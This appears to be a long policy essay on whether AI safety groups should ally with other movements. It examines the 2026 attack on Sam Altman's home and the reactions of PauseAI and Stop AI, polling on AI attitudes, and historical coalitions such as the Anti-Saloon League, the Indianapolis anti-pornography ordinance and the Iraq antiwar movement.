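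### The suspect's links to AI safety groups

The suspect joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat service, about two years before the attack. On December 3, 2025, he wrote there that "we are close to midnight" and that it was "time to actually act". According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), a moderator threatened to ban him if he called for violence. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI counted 34 messages from him, none with an explicit call for violence, and said that he had held no role, attended no events and joined no campaigns.

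He also visited the forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that protests at AI companies' offices. He asked there whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone told him it would. He had also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast, according to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Both groups had enforced their rules, but those rules could only control what people posted on their forums.

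PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally" and banned him from the server. A moderator began removing his messages, as is routine after a ban, but stopped once the group realised investigators might need them. PauseAI disclosed the removals itself. They would have looked like a cover-up if a reporter had discovered them first. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, also responded the same day. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible".

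Stop AI's two founders had once belonged to PauseAI, but Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, expelled them because they wanted to break the law in their protests. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that one of the founders was threatening to murder people at its offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of Stop AI's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI had already alerted security at the major AI companies and published a warning that he might be dangerous. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reproduces the warning. When reporters returned to the subject in April, Stop AI could tell them it had removed both founders the year before.

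### Approval on social media

AI safety groups condemned the attack, but some people online celebrated it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes an Instagram user who asked where to contribute to a bail fund, and a Reddit user who admired anyone able to "pour a good cocktail in this weather". Several people on X said the attack was justified, and one described the suspect and Mangione as "heroes".

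Nobody seems to have counted these posts, and a few striking examples can't show how common the feeling was. But they illustrate why allying with people who are angry at technology companies could be awkward for AI safety groups. Transformer contrasts the insiders who condemned the attack with outsiders who "seemed thrilled". The technology journalist Brian Merchant argued that the story appealed to people because it presents AI executives as powerful and almost unaccountable. Populist partners describe the companies the same way in their campaigns. Most of these partners would never endorse violence, but an AI safety group that shares their message can still find its name next to posts like these.

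### The parting with John Sherman

The Center for AI Safety had already faced a milder version of this problem with one of its own employees. It hired John Sherman, a former television producer and podcast host, as director of public engagement to reach people outside the field, much as an alliance would. Then podcast clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race would be for people to go to the companies' labs and "burn them down". The center parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, and said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values.

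Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that once people learned companies were risking their lives, the reasonable reaction would be to shut AI down. His explanation is believable, because people often talk about burning things down without meaning it. But a clip circulates without the explanation, and the words would have been much harder to defend after April 2026.

The Center for AI Safety was responsible for Sherman because it could have listened to his podcast before hiring him, and it could dismiss him. PauseAI was not responsible in this way for someone who wrote 34 messages on a public server. Responsibility for a partner organisation falls between these cases, because an AI safety group can check a partner's record in advance and leave the alliance afterwards, but it can't discipline the partner's members.

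### Who got the blame

Two days after the attack, White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". People replied that AI executives had also warned of disaster. Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but asked everyone to tone down the rhetoric.

In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of both groups, argues that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Weiss-Blatt's example was a 2024 documentary in which Sherman interviewed Elmore, who held a sign saying that humanity couldn't survive AI smarter than humans. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence. The connection to the attack was remote, because the suspect had posted on the server of PauseAI's global organisation,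 which is separate from Elmore's. A group can be blamed by association through several such links, and it can't anticipate all of them.

Weiss-Blatt's argument still deserves an answer, because the document that police found discussed extinction. If the allegations are true, ideas about AI helped determine the target, even if illness contributed to the act. PauseAI replied that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone. Transformer makes a similar case, adding that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. The comparison is imperfect, because AI campaigners often name a handful of companies and give much shorter deadlines. The claim that peaceful movements give desperate people an outlet also has a weakness in this case, since the suspect had found two peaceful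 groups and apparently took part in neither's campaigns.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people can easily confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. Lubrano thought ignoring people's concerns could feed resentment, but that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, also rejected blaming the AI safety community, but said preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort".

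After the attack, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences, but his colleague Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment, publicly objected to treating all critics as "doomers". Wolfe later read Lehane's full remarks and viewed them more favorably.

### What followed for AI safety groups

The clearest harm was to press coverage. Elmore was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. When she landed, she faced questions about a suspect she didn't know. She told Goldman that she had gone "back and forth" between work she was proud of and comments on a horrible event. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, worried that further attacks could make an overwhelmingly peaceful movement look violent.

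There is little sign of lasting damage to membership. The attack may have kept some people from joining, but PauseAI's sign-ups still surged five months later.

The effect on funding is harder to see. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) wrote in November that donors had given grassroots groups far less than other parts of AI safety. But these groups were short of money before the April attack, and donors rarely publish their reasons for refusing. Political donors, at least, were still giving. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported three weeks before the midterm elections that AI safety super PACs had become a major funding force, while the industry's main network had received no new donations in the previous quarter.

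Krishnan's accusation did not stop politicians in Washington from taking up AI safety. Trump's order on voluntary reviews, the Sanders–Casar bill and the Senate talks on catastrophic risk all came afterwards. This suggests that one attack by someone with no role in a movement need not cause lasting political damage, at least when the movement's organisations condemn it immediately and have a record of opposing violence. It does not show that the attack helped, and by September the hacking incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation had given politicians newer reasons to pay attention. A second attack, or one by a partner's employee, might be much more harmful.

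### Does opinion on AI change quickly?

If opinion on AI could turn within weeks, any alliance would be risky, because a useful partner could become an embarrassment within months. But people who say that opinion moves fast may mean any of four things: how much attention people pay to AI, what they think of it, how important they consider it relative to other issues, and how much the political parties disagree about it.

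Attention changes fastest. After Coxon's resignation, Fournes called the growth of interest in AI safety "dizzyingly fast" and urged readers to spend the next few days only contacting journalists and policymakers, protesting and speaking out. This advice makes sense only if the attention might not last. A temporary alliance that needs several weeks to agree on a statement would be too late to use such attention.

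Attitudes have been steadier. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, the reverse, or equally both. Gallup and Bentley University began asking in 2023 whether AI does more harm than good, the reverse, or equal amounts of each.

| Share of US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
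| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40% | 31% | 31% |

Pew's figure rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, then hardly moved for two years. Pew surveyed about 11,000 people in 2023 and 5,000 in 2025, which gives each result a margin of error of roughly one and a half to two points, so the fall from 52% to 50% could be chance. Gallup's nine-point fall was too large to be chance, and most of the people who left the "more harm" group seem to have moved to the middle answer.

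The two polls are consistent, because someone can worry about AI and still think it does as much good as harm. But a campaigner in 2024 could have cited Pew to argue that concern was holding steady and Gallup to argue that it was falling. Together, the polls suggest that attitudes can shift a lot within a year when millions of people first encounter a new technology, and then stay much the same for a long time.

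These results all predate the attack, so they can't show how it affected opinion. In NBC's survey from early 2026, far more respondents had a negative impression of AI than a positive one. Transformer reported that the balance was worse than for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The survey measured opinion at only one point, so it doesn't show whether opinion was changing.

AI's importance as a political issue has probably risen much faster than dislike of AI. In the 2022 midterms hardly any candidate talked about AI, and OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the vote. Four years later, a majority of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI and data centers had been a crucial or major factor. This is a large change, even though there is no identical earlier question for comparison. Concern about extinction has not necessarily risen as quickly. According to Transformer, a 2025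 poll by Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. An alliance can therefore gain from AI's growing importance while the concern that matters most to its AI safety members still ranks last with the public.

Voters divided by party more slowly than politicians did. In 2023 Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. By Pew's June 2025 poll the difference had disappeared, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI. Yet by the 2026 campaign, the two parties' members of Congress disagreed sharply on data centers, and AI-skeptic groups were spending mostly against Republicans. Voters often adopt their party leaders' views, so they may divide by party later.

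Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, said climate change had become polarised in the United States and that AI safety had to avoid this "at all costs". Polarisation would be worse for AI safety groups than a week of bad press, because attention to an attack fades when the next story arrives, while an issue that voters associate with one party can stay that way for decades. A partner's association with a party may therefore do more lasting harm than an offensive remark by one of its members.

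### Experiments on extreme tactics

Two sets of experiments by overlapping teams seem at first to disagree about how extremists affect support for a movement. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people learned about either moderate protests or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion. In all six, people supported a movement less when its protesters used extreme tactics, and in five they also supported its cause less. This happened largely regardless of their earlier views. They judged the tactics immoral and no longer felt that the protesters were people like themselves.

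*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments in which 2,772 participants read about a moderate faction and another faction of the same movement. The description of the moderates stayed the same, but the other faction's tactics or aims were sometimes radical. Radical tactics, including violence or property damage, increased support for the moderates because they made the moderates look more reasonable. Radical aims alone didn't have this effect.

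The results fit together if people harshly judge the group that uses the tactics but are kinder to a group they see as separate. An AI safety group would then gain or lose from a partner's conduct depending on whether the public can tell the two apart. A temporary alliance makes that harder, because a joint march or a shared name gives people a reason to treat the partners as one movement, as in the 2020 experiments. Groups that only support the same bill are closer to the situation in the 2022 experiments. PauseAI UK's separate brands in London and Elmore's expulsion of Stop AI's founders both helped people tell the groups apart.

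Neither study settles what effect attempted murder would have. The participants read short descriptions of factions, whereas a real attack brings weeks of coverage, frightened officials and opponents trying to blur the distinction between factions. The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy a few days after the attack that the movement was "gaining visibility and leverage, even as this radical fringe is criticized". This was an early impression, and much of the later growth had other causes.

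Evidence from real campaigns is mixed too. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, told Transformer that radicals can raise an issue's profile or tarnish everyone connected with it, particularly if they use violence. As an example of the positive effect, she cited Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactic, and Insulate Britain itself declared that its direct action had failed, but Social Change Lab credits the protests with making insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped moderate organisations win policy changes. Blocking roads is very different from throwing a firebomb, so the example gives little reason to expect a similar benefit from the events of April 2026.

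The risk of a damaging scandal also grows with the number of partners. To use an invented figure, suppose each partner has a 5% chance per year of a scandal serious enough to affect its allies, and that these scandals are independent. The chance of at least one in a year is about 10% with two partners, 40% with ten and 79% with thirty. A larger alliance therefore needs a faster way to expel a member or dissolve itself. The risk is also much lower for an alliance that lasts six weeks than for one that lasts years.

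### Whether an association sinks in slowly

A group that survives a single scandal might still worry that months of being mentioned alongside an unpopular partner will gradually change how people see it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from an experiment with 3,160 people. One chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

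The experiment didn't test reputations, and views on an economic policy may be easier to change than a dislike of extremists. Still, it gives some reason to think that a direct argument matters more than scattered, indirect messages. The greater danger to an AI safety group may then be an opponent who explicitly equates the group with a violent partner, as Krishnan did with "doomers". The same result suggests that the group should answer just as directly, saying what it shares with the partner and what it rejects. This would be more convincing if the group had published the limits of the alliance before anything went wrong.

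## Three older alliances whose outcomes are known

None of the AI alliances described so far is more than a few years old, so it is too early to tell how an awkward partner affects a cause over a decade. Three American alliances, concerning alcohol, pornography and the war in Iraq, provide evidence of this because they are over and scholars have studied how they ended.

### The Anti-Saloon League

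Reformers in Oberlin, Ohio, founded the Anti-Saloon League in 1893 to stop the sale of alcohol. Earlier campaigners had started their own party or made prohibition one item on a list of reforms, but the League asked politicians only for a "dry" vote. Kyvig (1979) explains in *Repealing National Prohibition* that the League relied on close elections. If each party can count on 48 of every 100 voters, the other four choose the winner, and a group that controls those four can bargain with both sides.

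The Anti-Saloon League didn't care which party a candidate belonged to, why he voted dry or whether he drank. Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011) reports that the League targeted 70 Ohio legislators who opposed it and drove all of them from office. The League then helped to defeat the state's governor in 1905.

This approach let the League work with people who had little else in common. Its base was the evangelical Protestant churches, which believed that drink kept people from God. Manufacturers wanted fewer accidents and more productive workers. Progressive reformers wanted to close saloons because city political machines bought votes there with drinks. Some labor unions and African-American leaders also supported prohibition.

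Fear of immigrants was another motive. In an interview for Carnegie Council's *The Crack-Up* (2019), the Harvard historian Lisa McGirr said that about 20 million people immigrated between 1880 and 1920. She said many white Protestants saw the saloons where working-class immigrants drank as a threat to an older American way of life.

In November 1913 the League called for a constitutional amendment. A later Congress could repeal an ordinary law if a few votes shifted, and the drys expected the number of immigrant voters who drank to grow. They therefore wanted to lock in their policy, and AI safety groups usually count lock-in as a risk. The amendment won a majority in the House in 1914 but not the two-thirds it needed. Three years later it passed the Senate by 65 votes to 20 and the House by 282 to 128, with almost equal support from the two parties. By January 1919 enough states had ratified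 it, and national Prohibition began a year later.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to the alliance, because the United States had entered the First World War in April 1917. The war made saving grain patriotic and made brewers with German names easy targets. McGirr thinks it put Prohibition "over the top", and Humanities doubts that the amendment would have succeeded without it. But Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League*, a short history by K. Austin Kerr, notes that the League and its allies had already won two-thirds majorities in both houses in the 1916 elections. Kyvig adds that 19 of the 23 states that held referendums on prohibition in the five years before ratification approved some form of it, although Ohio did so only on the third attempt. The alliance could probably have got an amendment through Congress without the war, though perhaps later and with more resistance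 in the states.

The amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them. About half of the 26 states that had already gone dry on their own still allowed some alcohol, so a voter could reasonably have expected to keep beer or wine. Congress then passed the Volstead Act to enforce the amendment and set the limit at half of one percent alcohol. According to Humanities, the act's severity left many supporters "wondering what they had signed up for." "Intoxicating" had worked like one of Critch's conflationary terms, and the partners discovered their disagreement only when the law took effect.

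The League's leaders also disagreed about what to do next. In Ohio State University's *Why Prohibition?*, Kerr describes one group that wanted to spend about thirty years persuading Americans not to drink, and another that wanted strict policing. Neither got the support it needed. Politicians who had traded a dry vote for the League's endorsement had not promised to fund enforcement. The League's own receipts also fell by more than $10,000 a month from 1923 to 1924 (Pegram, *Hoodwinked*, 2008).

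White supremacists revived the Ku Klux Klan in 1915, but it grew quickly only after 1920, when it promised Protestant towns that it would drive out bootleggers if the police would not. McGirr's book on Prohibition describes violent raids in Williamson County, Illinois, that forced many immigrants to leave. By the mid-1920s the Klan had between two and five million members, according to *Racism Runs Dry*, Garb's (2017) review of the book.

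Historians disagree about how closely the League worked with the Klan. Garb, following McGirr, says that Klan members worked alongside the League, and treats the League's failure to repudiate Klan violence as a sign that many League members were complicit. Pegram finds informal ties between some League officials and local Klans, and tolerance of pro-Klan leaders, but no extensive or lasting cooperation.

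Even on Pegram's milder account, the League was in a bad position. It had not needed the Klan to pass the amendment, but some of its officials turned to local Klans because enforcement was failing. An AI safety group might choose its partners carefully while campaigning for a law, then be tempted to accept an unsavoury group's help if the government neglects to enforce the law and no one else offers.

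The political backlash took about a decade. In 1928 immigrants and their children moved to the Democratic Party in large numbers to support Al Smith, an Irish Catholic who opposed both Prohibition and the Klan. McGirr argues that they stayed and helped form Franklin Roosevelt's coalition. Smith's religion and the Depression would have drawn many of them to the party anyway, so Prohibition explains only part of the shift.

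Former allies also left. The Harvard Gazette (2007) quotes McGirr as saying that the vigilantes appalled liberal progressives. John D. Rockefeller, who had given the League money, withdrew his support for Prohibition in a 1932 letter to The New York Times, reprinted in part by Oxford University Press. The Depression gave people another reason to want repeal, since a legal liquor trade promised jobs and tax revenue.

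The Eighteenth Amendment was repealed in December 1933, so the lock-in the League had worked for lasted less than 15 years. It is still the only amendment to have been repealed. But Prohibition did reduce drinking. Kerr reports that consumption in the early 1920s was about 30% of its earlier level and took a long time to recover after repeal. Anyone judging the alliance has to weigh this reduction against the Klan's raids and a federal prison population that, according to Garb, tripled between 1920 and 1930.

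The League's electoral method is the easiest part of its strategy for AI safety groups to copy. Public First already supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safety. However, Public First mostly has money, while the League could also deliver the votes of churchgoers in almost every district.

The failure to enforce Prohibition is a weaker guide to how AI restrictions would fare. Millions of people wanted to break the Volstead Act, and they could easily make alcohol at home. Few people could secretly train a frontier model, because the chips and electricity are so hard to hide. Mass defiance is more likely if a law takes away chatbots that people already use every day.

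### The Indianapolis ordinance

The feminists who wrote the Indianapolis ordinance against pornography lost their law almost immediately, while the Anti-Saloon League kept its law for years before losing it. Catharine MacKinnon, a legal scholar, and Andrea Dworkin, a writer, drafted the original version for Minneapolis in 1983. It treated pornography as discrimination and covered images and writing that showed the "graphic sexually explicit subordination of women" and also showed women in one of several listed situations. The ordinance would have let people sue publishers instead of having police arrest them.

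According to the Media Coalition, a free-speech group that opposed the measure, the mayor of Minneapolis vetoed it twice. William Hudnut, the Republican mayor of Indianapolis, then signed a version in 1984.

The political scientist Donald Downs studied the campaigns in both cities for his book *The New Politics of Pornography* (1989). In Indianapolis the sponsor was Beulah Coughenour, a conservative council member who had campaigned against the Equal Rights Amendment, one of the main goals of American feminism. The council passed the ordinance 24 to 5, and most of the votes in favor came from Republicans.

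MacKinnon and Dworkin objected to pornography because they believed it harmed women and kept them unequal, while many conservatives objected to its sexual content. Existing obscenity law suited the conservatives better because it is based on whether material offends community standards, but prosecutors found it hard to use. The ordinance gave conservatives a new legal way to restrict pornography and a civil rights argument for using it. The two sides had to agree only on the text, and each could give its own reasons for supporting it.

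The alliance gave the feminists an Indianapolis ordinance that they could not have passed alone. Booksellers and publishers sued at once, and a federal judge ruled the ordinance unconstitutional before the end of the year. The Seventh Circuit appeals court agreed on August 27, 1985, in *American Booksellers Association, Inc. v. Hudnut*. The city appealed again, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision without an opinion on February 24, 1986, according to the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *American Booksellers Association, Inc. v. Hudnut*.

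The ordinance failed because it restricted material based on its point of view. It would have banned a sexually explicit film that presented women as subordinate but allowed an equally explicit one that presented them as equals. Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate it, but reasoned that this only showed how powerful pornography is as speech. The conservative votes did not cause this defect, since the same text would have met the same objection if the mayor of Minneapolis had signed it.

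The alliance bears some responsibility for the split among feminists. The Feminist Anti-Censorship Taskforce filed a brief against the ordinance. The introduction to the published version, *Brief Amici Curiae of Feminist Anti-Censorship Taskforce, et al*, calls it both a legal brief and a political statement, intended partly to mobilise "a broad spectrum of feminist opposition" in a highly visible way. Some of these feminists thought the law would strengthen people who also opposed abortion and gay rights. But feminists had already argued bitterly about pornography at a 1982 conference at Barnard College, before anyone had drafted the ordinance. The partnership with conservatives gave the critics a better argument in a dispute that would have continued without it.

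The defeat hurt MacKinnon and Dworkin more than their conservative allies. The Encyclopedia of Indianapolis reports that efforts against pornography in the later 1980s relied on zoning and policing, as they had before 1984. Conservatives could therefore return to methods they already accepted. MacKinnon and Dworkin, however, now faced a precedent against their central legal idea, in a ruling that courts have cited widely and textbooks still reprint. Remmelt Ellen warned of the same danger in lawsuits against AI companies.

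An AI safety group faces the same legal problem when its partners want to control what chatbots say. Companies can challenge such rules as limits on speech, and might also challenge rules on training that way. A limit on the number of chips in a data center is probably safer from this challenge, since it applies whatever the model says. If an alliance puts both kinds of rule into one law, the law needs a clause that keeps the rest in force if a court strikes down one part.

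The political comparison is less close. Coughenour opposed much of what feminists wanted outside this one issue. Most parents, artists and neighbors of data centers don't object to preventing human extinction, even if they rarely think about it. The alliance behind the ordinance is more like one with MAGA populists than one with a parents' group, because progressives in the AI safety movement may object to the populists' other views.

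### The movement against the Iraq war

In the movement against the Iraq war, the partners mostly drifted apart without a quarrel. People who opposed war on principle had marched alongside Democrats who were angry at President George W. Bush, and both groups wanted Congress to end the war. On January 27, 2007, more than 100,000 people gathered in Washington for a rally organised by United for Peace and Justice, the largest antiwar coalition. Heaney and Rojas (2015) recall in the introduction to *Party in the Street* that the moment looked promising because Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and many people attributed their victory to the war.

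Less than three years later, the largest rallies drew only hundreds of people, according to *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement*, Reason's review of the book. The war in Iraq had not ended, and President Barack Obama was sending more troops to Afghanistan.

The political scientist Michael Heaney and the sociologist Fabio Rojas surveyed demonstrators at 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco, according to the University of Michigan press release *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011). Their article *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011) draws on the 5,398 questionnaires they collected. They also interviewed 40 antiwar leaders.

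| Share of demonstrators | January 2009 | November 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 37% | 19% |
| Members of third parties | 16% | 34% |

Percentages alone don't show who left, because a group's share can rise while its numbers fall. Suppose 100 people attended in January, including 37 Democrats and 16 members of third parties. Suppose 47 attended in November, including 9 Democrats and the same 16 third-party members, who now made up 34% of the crowd. Democrats would be 28 of the 53 people who stopped coming, or just over half. Actual attendance fell much more than this between 2007 and 2009, so many people who weren't Democrats must have left too.

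The November figure may also exaggerate the change. Heaney and Rojas surveyed only one rally that month, held in Washington by the Black Is Back Coalition, a radical group unlikely to attract many mainstream Democrats. But the wider trend doesn't depend on that rally. Reason, citing the book, reports that Democrats made up 36% to 54% of protesters at the movement's peak under Bush and only 20-something percent after 2009.

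The surveys also give evidence about motive. Democrats with stronger anti-Republican attitudes were more likely to attend antiwar rallies. When their own party took power, many trusted Obama to deal with the war and turned to other issues, such as health care. Thousands of people separately decided to spend their time on something else because being a Democrat mattered more to them than belonging to the antiwar movement. Heaney and Rojas (2015) stress in *Social Movements in a Polarized America* that no leaders made a deal and then betrayed it.

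The movement would have shrunk somewhat under any president. Heaney and Rojas also mention exhaustion after years of protest and a shortage of money after the 2008 financial crisis. But they found that the losses were disproportionately among Democratic activists, organisations and donors, which exhaustion alone would not explain.

According to Reason, the main antiwar groups worked harder to mobilise people in 2007 and 2008, but interest kept falling. United for Peace and Justice once had paid staff and a budget of over $1 million. By 2010 it had volunteers, no headquarters and less than $100,000.

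The people who remained formed smaller and more radical coalitions. In an earlier study, *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement*, Heaney and Rojas (2008) found that a split between antiwar coalitions weakened ties between former partners, although existing networks limited the damage.

Heaney and Rojas think that working with the Democrats was probably still the best strategy available to the antiwar movement, and that the movement never had much chance of changing war policy. Without Democrats, the rallies at the peak would have been roughly half to two-thirds as large. Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against economic inequality, kept away from parties and ended up with a much narrower base. Good Authority's *What happened to the antiwar movement* observes that the Tea Party, which worked most closely with a party, had the most success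 of the three, but it also had wealthy donors who liked its demand for low taxes.

AI safety groups may soon see whether their Democratic partners behave the same way. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027 after an election in which many of them attacked technology companies. Some of their voters may care about AI mainly because Trump is close to AI billionaires, and those voters could lose interest if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028. The antiwar movement began to decline after Democrats won Congress in 2006, so a fall in Democratic attendance at AI protests during 2027 would be an early warning.

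Other parts of the coalition have more reason to stay. A family living next to a data center hears the generators whichever party governs, whereas most antiwar protesters lived far from the fighting. MAGA populists might become more active under a Democratic president, because criticising the government would no longer mean criticising Trump. A coalition with members from both parties could lose supporters from one and gain them from the other, as long as the newcomers are willing to work with those who remain.

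### How much time they had

These alliances had time to lose a vote, recruit more supporters and try again. AI safety groups may not.

| Alliance | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Saloon League | Call for an amendment to ratification | 5 years 2 months |
| Anti-Saloon League | US entry into the war to ratification | 21 months |
| Anti-Saloon League | Ratification to repeal | Almost 15 years |
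| Indianapolis ordinance | First draft to final defeat in court | 2 to 3 years |
| Antiwar movement | Democrats' win in Congress to the low point in the surveys | 3 years |

The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. If it does, AI safety groups have at most about 13 months from December 2026. Even ratification at the League's wartime pace would take too long, and the ban took another year after ratification to come into force.

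Short timelines make some of the damage in these cases less important. Prohibition's opponents needed about a decade to turn immigrant voters into a national force, and a similar backlash against an AI law passed in 2027 would arrive in the late 2030s. By then the law would have either helped prevent a catastrophe or failed to. It would also matter less if partners left slowly, since an alliance that needs to last one year can survive losing half its members over three years.

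Mistakes in the demand itself become more serious. The League lost the House vote in 1914 and returned after the next election with more supporters. An AI alliance that loses a vote in 2027 might have no later election in which to replace its opponents. If it won with a text as vulnerable to legal challenge as the Indianapolis ordinance, companies could delay the law in court for longer than the forecast allows.

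If powerful AI takes ten years or more to arrive, the League's experience is a much better guide. There would be time for a partner's misconduct to change which party people vote for, and for a badly defined term to turn supporters into opponents. An AI safety group that is unsure how long it will take therefore can't dismiss either kind of damage.

In August 1917, four months after declaring war, Congress banned the production of distilled spirits until the war ended. This law is the closest match to AI's possible timetable. Because it was an ordinary statute rather than a constitutional amendment, it didn't need two-thirds majorities or the states' approval. The Anti-Saloon League had also spent years filling Congress with supporters of prohibition. An AI emergency might make a temporary halt to frontier training possible just as quickly, but an alliance that started recruiting legislators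 only after the emergency began would lack the League's head start.

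## Whether such an alliance is worth forming

The table compares the ten cases on five questions. In the three older cases, "gain" means what the Anti-Saloon League, the feminists and the peace activists got from their partners.

| Case | Shared ask | Gain | Break or strain | Side effects | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists, from 2022 | None agreed | None visible | AI safety people argued among themselves; no alliance formed | The feared lock-in never came | $40,000 sought for six months of coordination |
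| State-law ban, 2025–26 | Remove one clause from a budget bill | Better odds in a very close contest | A compromise nearly split the alliance | A child-safety bill lost momentum | No figure; campaigners rarely mentioned extinction |
| London march, 2026 | None; each group had its own | Press coverage and a larger crowd | The partners drifted apart | A blurred message | A stage shared with unrelated speeches |
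| Data center moratoria | Stop or pause construction | Probably weeks of delay to frontier compute | Neighbors stop once the project leaves | Projects may move elsewhere | Pressure to repeat doubtful claims about water |
| Pro-Human campaign | A superintelligence ban, then 33 principles | A wide audience; perhaps some influence on a voluntary review order | China; Congress or president | Charges of infiltration | Up to $8 million for advertising alone |
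| Midterm money, 2026 | Elect or defeat candidates | Friendly winners, though the money may not explain them | A public statement against Anthropic | AI safety may look Democratic | Reputation, after $40 million from Anthropic |
| Attack on Altman's home | None; an association without an alliance | None | PauseAI banned and condemned the suspect | Hostile questions, but no visible fall in sign-ups | Moderators' and leaders' time |
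| Anti-Saloon League | A "dry" vote | A constitutional amendment | Partners left over strict enforcement | Klan raids; repeal within 15 years | No total known |
| Indianapolis ordinance | One city law | The law, until courts struck it down | A deeper split among feminists | A lasting hostile precedent | Standing with other feminists |
| Antiwar movement | End the Iraq war | Crowds up to twice as large | Democrats left once their party won | A smaller, more radical remainder | A budget of over $1 million at its peak |

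Each alliance that won a policy vote focused on a single clause, amendment or ordinance. The partners in London shared only a general sentiment, and they got publicity. But a clear demand can still be a poor one. For example, "Don't build it here" is as clear as any demand in the table, but it has done little to slow frontier AI.

Most partners in these alliances drifted away or got what they wanted, and few alliances ended in betrayal. In the older cases, the worst damage came after the law had passed, when the Klan helped enforce Prohibition and court rulings on the Indianapolis ordinance set a precedent against the people who drafted it. An AI safety group should therefore consider who will enforce its law as carefully as who will help pass it.

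Ten cases are too few to estimate a success rate, especially when Sanders, Bannon and Blackburn recur in them. The cases are more useful for checking the arguments for and against these alliances.

### Do different fears call for the same actions?

Gideon Futerman, whose main field is the politics of solar geoengineering, made one of the broadest cases for alliances in 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. Futerman argued that, whatever one thinks of AI's abilities, the harm comes from a few companies deciding what to build with little outside say. If AI is a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together without understanding them, those companies will give unreliable systems power over people's lives. They may lose control of AI if it is close to superintelligence. In both cases it helps to slow or stop their research, reduce the hype and bring in outside scrutiny, so the two camps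 can act together without settling which is right. Futerman added that much smaller coalitions had held back solar geoengineering for at least a decade.

The people who have joined the backlash against AI have a common opponent. *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (Mickle, 2026) describes a Texas pastor whose friend's marriage nearly ended over an AI companion, an Idaho musician who found that AI had made songs with copyrighted music, and two Indiana farmers who learned that a data center was planned 300 yards from their home. None of them had been politically active before. The farmers began a campaign to unseat three county officials.

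But their complaints have different remedies. Rules for companion apps might satisfy the pastor, a licence fee might satisfy the musician, and another site might satisfy the farmers. A company could agree to all three and still train a larger model. Futerman is right about the opponent but only partly right about the actions. Independent audits and legal liability would help against both discrimination and loss of control. Competition law, which Futerman also recommends, is less certain to help. Breaking up a dominant AI company would reduce its power, but it could also leave more developers racing each other and make a pause harder to negotiate.

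One reader of Futerman's essay raised a different problem, that people in a large coalition stop saying things their allies would find strange. For example, an AI safety group that needs the neighbors' goodwill has a reason not to correct their claims about water.

### Can AI safety groups win without constituencies?

Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will eventually write AI laws and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape them. McCoy argues that AI safety groups can't match the industry's money and influence by persuasion, so they have to ally with "constituencies who can lend their power together". McCoy expects the people whom AI already affects most to fight hardest, and the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers.

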